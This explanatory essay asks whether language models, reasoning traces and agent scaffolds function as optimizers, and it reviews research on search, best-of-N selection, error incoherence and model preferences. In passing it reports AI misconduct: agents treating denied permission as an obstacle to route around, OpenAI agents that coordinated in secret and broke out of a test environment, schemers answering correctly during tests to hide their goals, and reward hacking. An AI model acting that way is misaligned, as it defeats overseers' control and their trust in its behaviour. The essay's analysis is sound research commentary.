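Инк, a Russian business magazine, reports that OpenAI researchers who examined models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra also connected the loss of transparency with factors other than pretraining: the models' architecture, training methods, and efforts to save computing power. The architecture could matter a great deal, since Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* reports that OpenAI recently changed it so that models can think for longer before producing each word of their reasoning.

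The fixed number of layers has so far been a good reason to doubt that a language model could run a deep, hidden search between one word and the next. Byrnes relied on a similar limit when he argued that models can't master a new subject from notes. If a model can run for longer before each word, it could in principle examine more lines of thought, one after another, as Stockfish does. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to repeat the patching experiments on the newest models, which requires access to their activations. The published studies of rhyme mostly used models whose parameters anyone can download, and OpenAI has not released Astra's.

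## Whether written reasoning and scaffolds add up to a search

Even if a network never compares possible outcomes while computing each word, it can compare them in writing. A reasoning model can use thousands of words to generate an idea, evaluate it and go back for another, and the software around it can run its own search. Critics who say that a language model is not an optimizer are talking about the network, but many people now use systems that combine the network with its written reasoning, and often with tools and other programs.

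### Searching in writing

In the 24 game, a player uses arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers, using each number once. Given 12, 13, 2 and 8, a reasoning model might write 12 + 13 − 8 + 2, calculate that this equals 19, reject it and try other combinations until it reaches 8 × (2 + 13 − 12). The text then contains the elements that the 2019 definition of an optimizer requires: possibilities, a target to check them against, and a choice that depends on the check.

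A chess engine's program guarantees that it considers every legal move except those it can safely ignore, and that it chooses a move based on the results. A reasoning model can do the same only through the text it writes, and nothing guarantees that it will write the necessary steps when they are needed.

Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, tested six models, including OpenAI's o3, on the 24 game and other puzzles. One model kept returning to 12 + 13 − 8 + 2, which equals 19, not 24. Another repeated the same loop about 90 times, until it reached its output limit. The researchers call an exploration systematic if every step follows the rules, it reaches a solution, and no step is superfluous. This standard is strict, since even a chess engine repeats a lot of work when it searches ten moves deep and then starts again at eleven. But the models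 also failed in more obvious ways, such as skipping possibilities.

Skipping matters more as problems get deeper. Suppose a model explores a tree that forks in two at every junction, and at each junction it keeps the branch it needs with probability $q$. Lu and colleagues calculate that, with unlimited time, it finds at least one of $m$ solutions at depth $d$ with probability

$$P = 1-\bigl(1-q^{\,d-1}\bigr)^m.$$

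With $q = 0.95$ and ten solutions, this is almost 100% at depth 10, 57% at depth 50 and 6% at depth 100. The formula treats the solutions as independent, so its result is too high when they lie close together. Still, it explains how a model could look flawless on short problems and fail badly on long ones.

Go allows a more direct comparison with search programs. *TsuGO* (Bai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses life-and-death problems, in which a player has to find the move that saves or kills a group of stones. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model tested, solved 80% of the easy problems when given four candidate moves and 65% without them. On hard problems, it solved 33% with candidates and 19% without. A blind tree search with 200 tries per problem solved 33% of the easy problems with candidates, but only 5% without. KataGo, a Go engine that uses a neural network to guide its search, solved more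 than 40% of the hard problems without candidates.

Bai and colleagues conclude that language models fall between blind and guided search, with most of them closer to blind. Gemini beat KataGo on the easy problems without candidates, 65% to 49%, so the ranking varies across settings. When models failed, they had often not considered the right move, or had considered it only briefly before moving on.

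### Look-ahead that hardly affects the choice

A model can also write out a search and then ignore most of it. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had models play four-in-a-row on a four-by-nine board. They used GPT-5 to turn 9,696 pieces of written reasoning, from 14 models, into trees of the moves each model had considered. The models looked fewer than two moves ahead on average, counting each side's moves separately. An earlier study estimated that human players looked four to six moves ahead, but it inferred this from their moves rather than from written reasoning.

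The researchers then tried to use each tree to predict the chosen move. One method passed values back from the deepest positions, as a chess engine does. Another scored only the position immediately after each candidate move. The shallow method predicted better for every model they could analyse. When only one method was right, it was the shallow one 1,236 times and the deep one 512 times.

For three of the models, the researchers also deleted parts of the reasoning and had the model choose again. The choice changed in 32 to 60% of turns when they deleted the stated decision and everything about the chosen move, but in about 1% at most when they deleted the longest discussion of a rejected move. When they put back only the paragraphs about the chosen move's immediate effects, the choice changed in 2.5 to 4.5% of turns. Putting back the deeper look-ahead as well made almost no difference.

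What a model writes does affect what it does, but its analysis of distant positions, the part that most resembles a chess engine's search, seems to have little effect. One reason for caution is that the scores included threats such as three in a row, which already provide a good deal of information about the next move. A paragraph about immediate effects might also contain a judgment the model reached by looking further ahead. And, as Chen and colleagues suggest, ignoring distant positions may be sensible for a model that often gets them wrong.

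A block-stacking study seems at first to support the other side. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 3 Pro to pull particular blocks out of many towers and stack them in a given order. LAMA, a classical planning program that uses search, failed at about 25 goal blocks, while Gemini found the shortest possible plan for some problems with more than 100.

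But a planner can solve these problems without comparing alternatives. Each goal block stood in its own tower, so the planner only has to move the blocks above each one to the table and then build the new tower from the bottom up. Each move takes two actions, one to lift the block and one to put it down. If three goal blocks have 3, 0 and 5 blocks on top of them, and the one that goes at the bottom is already on the table, uncovering them takes 16 actions and stacking them takes 4. Gemini's written reasoning suggests that it followed a procedure like this. When each tower contained two goal blocks, it still found a valid plan about 58% of the time, but it found the shortest plan in only 10% of problems, down from 21%, and its plans were typically 25 to 35% longer than necessary.

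A known procedure can therefore work better than a search, just as a missile that aims by formula doesn't need to try out different flights. This may also help explain the behavior of the newest models. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) reports that Astra's solutions are about as deep as other models' but involve less branching and trial and error. Astra may be better at choosing where to search, or it may do more of its searching without writing it down.

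### Feedback from tools

Reasoning alone, however long, gives a model no information about the world beyond what is already in its parameters and prompt. A scaffold can supply information from outside. In ReAct, a common design that Lu and colleagues mention, the model alternates between reasoning and using tools. For example, a programming agent might run a set of tests, get three failures, change the code and run the tests again.

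An agent runs the same kind of loop as a thermostat, but McCarthy's heating system could not represent that a valve had stuck. An agent that gets an error message can read it, guess the cause and try another approach. This ability makes the agent useful, but it is also why the agent may treat a refusal of permission as another fault to work around.

Feedback can make an agent quite reliable even when most of its attempts fail. Suppose each attempt at a repair works 30% of the time, independently of the others, and the tests always show whether it worked. Within ten attempts, the agent succeeds with probability $1-0.7^{10}$, or about 97%. Without the tests, it would have to submit its first attempt, which would be right 30% of the time. More attempts help only if they differ, so a model that keeps proposing the same failed repair, like the one that kept making 19, gains nothing from them.

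Engineers can predict whether a missile's corrections will reduce its error, but nobody can do this for a programming agent, whose fix for one bug may cause two more.

Whether an agent is searching also depends on whether it can undo its actions. If it restores the old files after each failure, it can try twenty versions of a program and keep the best, like the person with the teleporter in Demski's example. An agent that has emailed a supplier can't take the email back and see how the supplier would have responded to a different one. It can only adjust what it does next, as a guided missile does. The same model in the same kind of loop may therefore be searching in one job and only steering in another.

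### A language model inside a tree search

*Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) describes two ways developers can help a model organize its search. Methods such as Tree of Thoughts keep the tree in software outside the model. The model proposes next steps, and the software decides which to continue. Other methods, such as Stream of Search, train the model on searches written out as text. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) describes designs in which language models propose and evaluate options inside a classical search algorithm. *Neural Chain-of-Thought Search* (2026) argues that reasoning models usually commit to one direction without weighing others. It proposes pausing the model after each step to score several possible ways to continue.

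Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, tried both approaches on chess and other board games. They trained a 2.7-billion-parameter network, with the same design as Google's Gemini models, entirely on games written as text. Given a position, it could list the legal moves, estimate the chance of winning with each, and write out the position after a given move. A search program could therefore use the network to apply the rules of the game as well as to evaluate moves.

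The external version used Monte Carlo tree search, as AlphaZero did. In each simulation, the program follows a line of moves down the tree, favouring moves that the network rates highly or that it has rarely tried. When it reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program uses the result to update its estimate of every move on the path. If the network's output is garbled, the program scores that position minus infinity and never returns to it.

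The network had an estimated chess rating of 2923 without any search, 2988 with 100 simulations per move, and 3209 with 2,000. These ratings refer to fast games, for which the searching version was too slow. AlphaZero used about 10,000 simulations per move, and traditional engines examine up to millions of positions.

For the internal version, Schultz and colleagues trained the network further on small search trees written as text. The network then wrote its own tree in a single run before choosing a move. In one position, it first rated a losing or drawing move highest, then followed its top three moves one step further and switched to the only one that won. It played better when it could write larger trees. Here the written look-ahead affected the choice, so the shortsightedness that Chen and colleagues found can't be a fixed limit of such networks. In the training trees, deeper positions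 properly determined the value of the first move, but ordinary text rarely provides examples like this.

In chess, Stockfish can supply a good score for any position, but most work has no equivalent. Schultz and colleagues acknowledge that how to score an ordinary conversation is still an open question. Outside games, a search usually has to rely on a scorer learned from examples, which will misjudge some cases.

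### The hospital planner

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope describe a hospital planner in which a language model proposes $N$ plans and a classifier trained on past plans picks the one least likely to lead to a lawsuit. They argue that the classifier's score is less like the system's true goal than like a Bayesian update on the model's prior, which is the set of probabilities it gave to plans before they were scored.

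Some arithmetic helps to test both this and their prediction that a large $N$ would yield plans that fool the classifier, and not creative schemes. Suppose that the model proposes one bad plan, to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate, with probability 0.001, and that the classifier always gives it the best score. The software will choose it whenever it appears at least once among the $N$ plans, which happens with probability

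$$1-(1-0.001)^N.$$

Suppose also that 5% of the model's plans are excellent and that the classifier ranks them just below the bad one.

| Plans compared ($N$) | Chance of choosing the bad plan | Chance of choosing an excellent plan |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 40% |
| 100 | 10% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 37% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | under 0.01% |

The planner gets better up to roughly 80 plans and then gets worse. The model and the classifier stay the same, but a longer search is more likely to find the classifier's worst mistake.

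Selecting the best of $N$ sampled plans also updates the model's prior over plans. Let $u$ be the share of the model's plans that score worse than a given plan. If that plan is in the batch, it is selected when the other $N-1$ all score worse, which has probability $u^{N-1}$. It has $N$ chances to be in the batch, so selection multiplies its prior probability by $N u^{N-1}$. With $N = 10$, a plan that scores better than 90% of the others becomes 3.9 times as likely, while the median plan becomes about 50 times less likely.

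The average logarithm of this factor, over the plans the software chooses, is the KL divergence from the prior. For the winning plan, $\log u$ averages $-1/N$, so the divergence is

$$\log N+(N-1)\left(-\frac1N\right)=\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}.$$

The formula gives a divergence of 1.4 at $N=10$, 5.9 at 1,000 and 8.2 at 10,000. It assumes that the model draws its plans independently, no two plans tie, and the software always takes the best. If plans can tie, the formula gives only an upper limit. In the hospital example, a planner that always chose the bad plan would have a divergence of $\log 1000$, or 6.9, however many plans it compared, because two copies of the same plan always tie.

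The score updates the prior, but with enough plans the update is large enough to override it. In the same way, reward training can override a model's starting habits when the penalty for drifting from them is very small.

The prior still protects against very rare plans. The factor $N u^{N-1}$ cannot exceed $N$, so a plan with a prior probability of one in a billion has at most a one in 100,000 chance of being chosen from 10,000 plans, however well it scores. A scheme would win regularly only if the model already proposed it fairly often and it scored extremely well. Belrose and Pope give a good reason to doubt that it would score that well. A plan to blackmail the administrators should not get the best score from a classifier trained on old hospital plans, because replacing the blackmail with more mentions of checking and cleaning would raise the score.

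This argument is persuasive about a crude classifier but less persuasive about a scorer that can predict consequences. Suppose the hospital replaced the classifier with a capable language model that forecast lawsuits accurately. The model would no longer give endless cleaning a high score. But it might correctly predict that falsified records would keep the hospital out of court, and it would then give a high score to a plan to falsify them. Improving the scorer exposes a fault in the objective, because a hospital doesn't want to avoid lawsuits by every possible means.

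### Scorers that are hard to fool

A long search looks much better with an exact checker. A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from what came before. If a model writes a correct proof once in a thousand attempts on average, it has a 63% chance of finding at least one in 1,000 attempts and is nearly certain to find one in 10,000. These are the same odds as in the hospital planner example, but here the rare item that gets the best score is the one people want. Bohnet and colleagues had such a checker for their block-stacking plans, a program that tests whether a plan obeys the rules and reaches the goal.

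An exact checker also removes much of the pressure towards extremes, because all passing answers tie. Suppose 2% of a model's programs are correct and one in 10,000 is a cheat that passes the same tests. About half a percent of the passing programs will be cheats, whether the model writes a hundred programs or a million. A scorer that ranks programs instead of just passing or failing them could end up choosing a cheat almost every time.

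A good test suite is nearly an exact checker, but it covers only the cases somebody thought of. Even a proof checker confirms only the theorem as someone wrote it, which may not be the theorem they meant.

A learned scorer can sometimes remain useful under a lot of search. The one that Schultz and colleagues trained was far from perfect, yet the player kept improving as they added simulations. The scorer's errors were probably small in most positions, and searching further ahead corrected some of them, because a mistaken estimate tends to become apparent a few moves later. The hospital's classifier gets no such correction because it never uses information about what happens to a patient.

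### A goal outside the network

Turner's worry about scaffolds concerns what people will do with language models. He raised it in a 2024 memo, *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, in which he saw no good evidence that future models would threaten humanity by themselves, without a prompt that set them a large task. He also worried about competitive pressure to automate decisions throughout the economy.

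His worry about scaffolds is in some tension with the critics' case against a goal slot inside the network, because the part of a scaffold's prompt where the user writes the task is much like such a slot. If the user replaces "find the bug" with "find a cheaper supplier", the same model and tools work on that instead. Developers get this flexibility with little extra work, because the model has already learned to follow many kinds of instructions.

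People can at least read and change a goal in the prompt. But on a long project, the user's prompt soon becomes a small part of what steers the agent. The agent acts mostly on text it wrote itself, such as plans, notes and instructions to other copies of itself, and a misreading on the first day can persist in all of them. Agents can also take harmful actions that nobody asked for, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke out of their test environment in July 2026. Turner was right that scaffolds deserved attention, but his point about instructions explains only some of what has gone wrong since.

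A system can be an optimizer even when its central part isn't one. In Stockfish, the neural network that evaluates positions rates one position at a time without searching, but the engine as a whole does search. The hospital planner and the chess player with 2,000 simulations meet the 2019 definition in the same way, regardless of what happens inside their language models. An ordinary agent, with tools but no scoring rule, is a less certain case. It meets the definition only if its written reasoning actually compares options and that comparison determines what it does. The four-in-a-row results are a reason not to assume this from how the text looks.

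The label also gives little information about how hard a system searches. A planner that compares two plans is an optimizer, but it can at most double the probability of any plan the model could already propose. Repeated choices can have a much larger effect. If software picks the best of four options at each of ten steps, it examines only 40 options but can make a particular sequence of steps up to $4^{10}$, or about a million, times as likely. Belrose and Pope concede in a footnote that a real optimizer inside a network would be very unlikely to use a single round of random search, as their planner does, though they expect its core dynamics to be similar. That may well be true, but a search that chooses at every step can reach plans that a single round would almost never find.

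## Whether a model's errors and choices point to a single goal

A chess engine picks every move by the same score, and anyone who watched a few games would guess that its goal was to win. If a language model pursued one objective in this way, its errors should mostly be in the same direction, and its choices should fit a single ranking of outcomes. Researchers can check both without looking inside the network.

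### One motive or many

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, doubts that models pursue a single goal. He is criticizing the argument that training will inevitably make powerful AI seek power. According to that argument, power helps with nearly every goal, so a system that learns to achieve many goals in many settings will learn to seek power in general. Amodei says this assumes that a model focuses obsessively on a single, narrow goal and works out everything else as a means to it. Anthropic's researchers have found that models are messier than that and pick up a wide range of humanlike motivations, or personas, from pretraining. Amodei believes later training mostly selects among these rather than installing a new goal. Later training can also teach a model how to go about its work, so the model doesn't have to derive its methods from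 the goal alone.

Amodei still thinks the danger is real. Models develop many odd behaviours, and he expects some of these to be focused and persistent, since models stay coherent for longer as they learn to do longer tasks. He expects some of those to be destructive too. A model might imitate the rebellious AIs of science fiction, decide that humanity deserves extinction for eating animals, or conclude that it is in a video game where it wins by defeating everyone else. It could even seek power because of its personality, as a person might enjoy being an evil mastermind more than achieving the mastermind's goals. But he rejects the idea that anyone can show from first principles that catastrophe is inevitable, or even probable.

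Yudkowsky replied that this misdescribes the argument. The usual thought experiment has a superintelligence that wants only paperclips, but he says that is because a single want is easier to explain. A superintelligence that wanted paperclips and staples, or a hundred things, would be just as bad for everyone else.

Some arithmetic supports him. Suppose a system has 1,000 units of resources. It spends $x$ on one thing it values and $y$ on another, and it maximizes

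$$100\,(1-e^{-x})+\ln(1+y).$$

The first thing is initially worth 100 times as much per unit as the second, but its value soon levels off, while the value of the second keeps growing slowly. The best split is where another unit would add the same value to either, at about $x = 11.5$ and $y = 988.5$. The system has two motives and puts 99% of its resources into the second. If both values grew logarithmically, it would divide the resources more evenly but still leave nothing for anyone else.

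Having many motives is therefore no protection by itself. But the example assumes that the system maximizes the total, which Amodei also disputes. A programming agent might understand an argument that taking over the world would slightly improve its chances of finishing a program, and still just write the program, because its training shaped it to write programs. Yudkowsky's reply addresses the number of motives but doesn't show that a model will act on them as a maximizer would.

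### Two kinds of error

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) studied whether failing models consistently pursue the wrong thing or just behave erratically, like the "hot mess" of the title. They did the research in a fellowship program at Anthropic.

Their method uses a standard piece of statistics. Imagine a bathroom scale that always shows 2 kilograms too much, and another that shows 2 too much or 2 too little at random. Both have an average squared error of 4. The first scale's error is all bias, which is the distance between the average reading and the truth. The second scale is right on average, so its error is all variance, the scatter of readings around their average. In general,

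$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance},\qquad \text{incoherence}=\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}.$$

The researchers applied this to a model by giving it the same task many times. An incoherence of 0 means that the model makes the same mistake every time, as a system with the wrong goal might, while an incoherence of 1 means that its mistakes cancel out on average.

For multiple-choice questions, one version of the calculation represents an answer by giving the chosen option a 1 and every other option a 0, then adds up the squared differences between the model's answer and the correct one. Suppose a model gets a question wrong with probability $e$ and always picks the same wrong option when it does. Each wrong answer adds an error of 2, so the average error is $2e$. The model's average answer is off by $e$ on each of two options, so the squared bias is $2e^2$. The rest of the error,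 $2e(1-e)$, is variance. Incoherence is the variance divided by the average error, or $1-e$, which is also the model's accuracy on this question.

| How the model answers | Accuracy | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 99% of the time on every question | 99% | 0.0002 | 0.0198 | 99% |
| Right 90% of the time on every question | 90% | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |
| Always right on nine questions in ten, always wrong on the tenth | 90% | 0.2 | 0 | 0% |
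| Right 10% of the time on every question | 10% | 1.62 | 0.18 | 10% |

The measure distinguishes the second and third models, which are equally accurate but fail in quite different ways. It does not show how often a model fails. The first model is the most incoherent of the four even though it is almost always right.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested reasoning models from the summer of 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3. They gave the models two sets of multiple-choice exam questions (GPQA and MMLU), software repairs, and questions about safety. On all of these tasks, variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. The researchers call this their most robust finding.

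One reader asked whether this was obvious, since harder tasks cause more mistakes. I don't think it is, or at least the definition doesn't guarantee it.

In the table, questions with more mistakes have lower incoherence. The share of variance rises only if the extra mistakes differ from one run to the next, as they evidently did on long tasks.

Longer reasoning may not itself cause incoherence. Incoherence rose sharply when a model happened to reason for longer than usual on the same question. But when the researchers raised models' reasoning budgets on GPQA through the developers' settings, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Unusually long reasoning may often be a sign that a run has already gone wrong.

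Averaging several answers also reduces incoherence. With o4-mini, variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed the same. For the second model in the table, averaging nine answers would cut the variance from 0.18 to 0.02 and the incoherence from 90% to 50%. An agent can rarely do this because it usually can't undo its actions and start again.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), the paper behind the blog post, groups the MMLU questions by difficulty, measured by how long a reference model reasoned about them. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones on the easier questions but more incoherent on the hardest group. This is because bias on the hardest group fell with model size about as quickly as on easy questions, while variance fell much more slowly.

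In the experiment that comes closest to the chess engine, researchers tried to train small networks to be mesa-optimizers. They wrote a program that finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function by repeatedly stepping in the steepest downhill direction. The bowl curved 50 times more sharply in one direction than in another, which makes the route awkward to follow. They then trained transformers of various sizes to predict the program's next step, written out in digits, and let each network follow its own predictions.

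Larger networks got closer to the lowest point. As size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, so the remaining errors were increasingly erratic. The researchers conclude that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably. That describes these networks fairly, but the training data contained only one objective, so there was no wrong goal for them to learn. A small network that stalled halfway to the lowest point counted as biased, though it had only failed to keep descending.

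### What the measure leaves out

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, objects to the word "incoherence". In ordinary English, an incoherent agent undermines itself and gets little done. The post's hypothetical example is a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. By the "Hot Mess" paper's definition, this model is more than 99.9% incoherent, but it rarely makes a mistake, and its score is no reason to think it would fail to pursue goals that conflict with ours. The same definition makes a broken model that gives the same answer to every question perfectly coherent.

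The post also disputes the claim that larger models are more incoherent in several settings, and argues that most of the experiments show incoherence staying the same or falling. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, answered that two of the three settings show a clear rise. But one of those two is a survey of experts' impressions of various AI systems, and the other is the experiment with the bowl. The third setting used actual language models, and its results were mixed. The critics are right that this is weak evidence that incoherence increases with scale.

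The survey extends one that Sohl-Dickstein published in 2023, in which experts ranked animals, people, organizations and machines. They tended to judge the more intelligent ones less coherent. One participant in the LessWrong discussion pointed out that, on this view, a thermostat is a more coherent agent than Google. That seems right, and it's a good reason not to treat this kind of coherence as a measure of danger. Google pursues many loosely related projects, some of which conflict, and it affects the world far more than any thermostat does.

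Another of the paper's authors conceded part of the criticism, saying that "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been a more precise name for what they measured. This author said they had not studied how few errors a model makes or whether the errors within a single run are consistent, and agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results imply, especially for superintelligence.

Consistency within a run matters a great deal in judging whether a model pursues a goal. Suppose ten copies of an agent each pursue a different wrong goal for a week. Their failures would vary widely, so they would count as incoherent on the measure, even though each copy pursued a single goal throughout. If the copies can communicate, their failures may not stay so varied. The OpenAI agents that broke out of their test environment in July 2026 belonged to a group that had coordinated in secret.

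The newer abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* uses "error-incoherence" where the conference abstract used "incoherence", and the revised blog post presents the results as "a piece of evidence" about future failures. The paper still predicts that advanced AI will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents but will be less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. In the blog post's example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down.

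Sohl-Dickstein apologized for parts of the blog post, which he said they had put together hastily, but he defended the paper. He would much rather face a model whose errors are nearly all variance, because any unintended goal it pursued would probably differ between copies and change from day to day. He also trusts trends measured on real systems more than thought experiments about superintelligence, since they have often held as models grew.

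A reader on LessWrong gave a better reason to care about the measure, which is that it can test a prediction of Yudkowsky's. He expects a powerful AI to become very good at achieving goals in general, while its training only loosely determines which goals it has. Such a system should fail consistently, because it would keep taking the most effective route to its goal. Langosco's game-playing system failed this way when it kept running right and ignored the coin. If capable models mostly fail erratically, that counts against Yudkowsky's prediction. The same reader thought an honest summary would call the results extremely weak evidence about much more capable AI. That seems about right, since the results come from 2025 models on tasks with known answers.

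The measure is least useful for detecting a schemer. Sohl-Dickstein says that a schemer's failures would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about something nobody wanted. This is true once the schemer acts on its goal. During testing, though, a competent schemer would deliberately give the right answers, so its only measurable errors would be occasional slips, and it would look friendly and slightly erratic.

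Erratic failures can also have different causes. Another forum post, *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, distinguishes between an agent that loses track of an instruction during a long task, an agent that never asks for information it needs, and an agent that has all the facts and still chooses badly. It proposes repeating failed runs with the relevant instruction inserted just before the decision. If the agent then behaves well, it had only lost track. The post predicts that losing track will explain most of the incoherence in long runs, but offers no data. The test is sensible because only bad choices made with all the facts give us much evidence about a model's goals.

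### "Dynamical systems, not optimizers"

The original blog post also made the broader claim that language models are dynamical systems and not optimizers. The revised version says they are "natively" dynamical systems and have to be trained to act as optimizers.

A dynamical system is anything whose next state follows from its present state by some rule, which may involve chance. Language models fit this description because the text so far determines the probabilities for the next word, which is then added to the text. Stockfish and the program that steps down the bowl fit it too, and both are optimizers. Calling language models dynamical systems therefore doesn't settle whether they are optimizers.

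The paper's main argument is that systems that act as optimizers of a fixed loss (a quantity to be made as small as possible) have "measure zero" among all dynamical systems. A system picked at random would have no chance of being one, just as a number picked at random between 0 and 1 has no chance of being exactly one half.

Whether this is true depends on how strictly one defines an optimizer. Take a system with only two changing numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, that obeys

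$$\frac{dx_1}{dt}=-(ax_1+bx_2),\qquad \frac{dx_2}{dt}=-(cx_1+dx_2).$$

It takes the steepest path down some loss only if $b$ and $c$ are exactly equal, which never happens if someone draws them at random. By that standard, optimizers do have measure zero. But suppose an optimizer only has to keep getting closer to a target, here the point where both numbers are zero, by whatever path. This requires that $a$ and $d$ are positive and that

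$$ad>\left(\frac{b+c}{2}\right)^2.$$

Drawing all four coefficients uniformly at random between −1 and 1 gives a system that passes about 16% of the time. With 100 variables instead of two, at least 100 coefficients would all have to be positive, and the chance of that alone is below one in $10^{30}$. So the paper is right that a complicated system picked at random will almost never make steady progress towards anything.

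Language models come from training, however, not from a random draw. The LessWrong post answers the argument with a quote from Claude Opus 4.5, which pointed out that systems that write grammatical English or do arithmetic also have measure zero. By the same reasoning, nobody should expect a language model to produce a sentence. Belrose and Pope made a similar reply to the counting argument for scheming. Both arguments count possibilities and ignore what training does, though one is meant to show that AI will probably scheme and the other that it probably won't optimize.

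Sohl-Dickstein accepted Claude's answer and said that it was his point, because almost every useful property of a system takes work. That is a much weaker claim, which few people would deny. Companies are already putting a lot of work into agents that can finish long tasks, which requires the agents to notice and correct their own mistakes. Sohl-Dickstein replied that this work reduces errors overall without favouring either kind, so it remains unclear which kind will dominate the remaining errors.

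The paper divides bias into two parts: the gap between what a model does and what its training rewarded, and the gap between what the training rewarded and what the developers wanted. Greater capability should shrink the first part, along with the variance, but it does not shrink the second. If a badly designed training test rewards cheating, a better model will cheat more reliably, and nearly all of its remaining error will be bias. The authors therefore conclude that reward hacking deserves relatively more attention. Here the paper comes closest to agreeing with people who use the chess engine as a warning, because it allows that a very capable model could consistently pursue the wrong objective if its developers had trained it to.

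### Whether models rank outcomes consistently

A model's choices could also reveal a goal, even if the model makes few errors. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and asked which they would prefer. The outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and the models had to answer with only "A" or "B".

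One test measured how often a model's preferences form a cycle, in which it prefers the first outcome to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. If each choice were a coin toss, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form cycles. In the largest models, fewer than 1% did.

The researchers also fitted a utility function to each model's choices. This gives every outcome an average value $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$. To predict how often a model will prefer one outcome to another, the researchers divide the difference between the two average values by the combined spread,

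$$z=\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}},$$

and take the share of a normal distribution that lies below $z$. If one outcome is worth 1 more than the other and the spreads are 0.6 and 0.8, then $z$ is 1 and the model should choose the better outcome 84% of the time. These functions predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average value of its possible results, as a utility maximizer would.

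Some rankings were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. More encouragingly, larger models tended to give lower rankings to outcomes in which an AI gained power by force.

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models in a meaningful sense. The models' preferences are impressively consistent, which counts against the view that models only parrot scattered opinions. But a consistent ranking isn't necessarily a goal. House prices rank every house in a city without cycles, and they don't make anything happen. A utility function also doesn't imply a single narrow aim, because a person with a hundred different concerns can have one if their preferences are consistent.

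Forcing models to choose may also make them look more decided than they are. The researchers ask each question with the options in both orders. If a model always answers "A", the two results cancel out and the researchers record it as indifferent. This keeps a preference for the letter A out of the ranking, but it also makes one kind of inconsistency look like a lack of opinion.

In another part of the study, the researchers had Llama 3.3 70B simulate the preferences of more than 30 politicians and other political entities, to compare the models' politics with those of real people. If one model can simulate that many sets of preferences, the ranking it gives when nobody assigns it a role may belong to one more character, which is close to what Amodei believes. Different large models also gave similar rankings, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because the models learned from much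 the same text.

The test most relevant to the chess comparison asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option they had ranked highest just over 60% of the time, whereas a chess engine picks its top-ranked move every time. The test also measured only what models said they would choose, not whether they would act on those choices or put any effort into them.

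### How hard models try

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, did measure effort. They define goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use the abilities it has towards the goal it has been given:

$$\text{GD}=\frac{\text{actual result}-\text{random result}}{\text{result with full use of abilities}-\text{random result}}.$$

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but the readings were noisy. The model's score was its improvement over random choices, divided by the improvement it would have made by fully using its measuring ability. If random choices gave towers of 15 centimetres on average, full use of that ability would give 18, and the model managed 17, its score would be two thirds. This separates failing to use an ability from lacking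 it, because a model that measures poorly still scores 1 if it fully uses the ability it has.

The researchers measured what each model could do by testing the parts of a task separately, such as by asking only for the height of a block. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest and may have reached it.

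The models usually failed by taking too few measurements. Every model took fewer when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without them. For blocks about 8 centimetres tall, the noise in a single reading is about 0.8 centimetres. If one block is half a centimetre taller than another, one reading of each identifies the taller block only 67% of the time. Sixteen readings of each would raise this to 96%.

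Models did slightly better when encouraged to "really go for it" and worse when told that their answer didn't matter. They ranked in roughly the same order on every task, including one where their tower fell and they could either rebuild it or give up. This suggests persistence is a fairly stable trait of each model, not just a product of the prompt.

None of the eight models behaved like a chess engine, which keeps searching while it has time left. But these are old models. The researchers had to leave out reasoning models, which kept making up measurement results, and they tested no scaffolds. An agent that works on a mathematics problem for a day and a half, as Claude did in 2026, doesn't stop after one measurement, so the results don't establish a limit on what language models can do.

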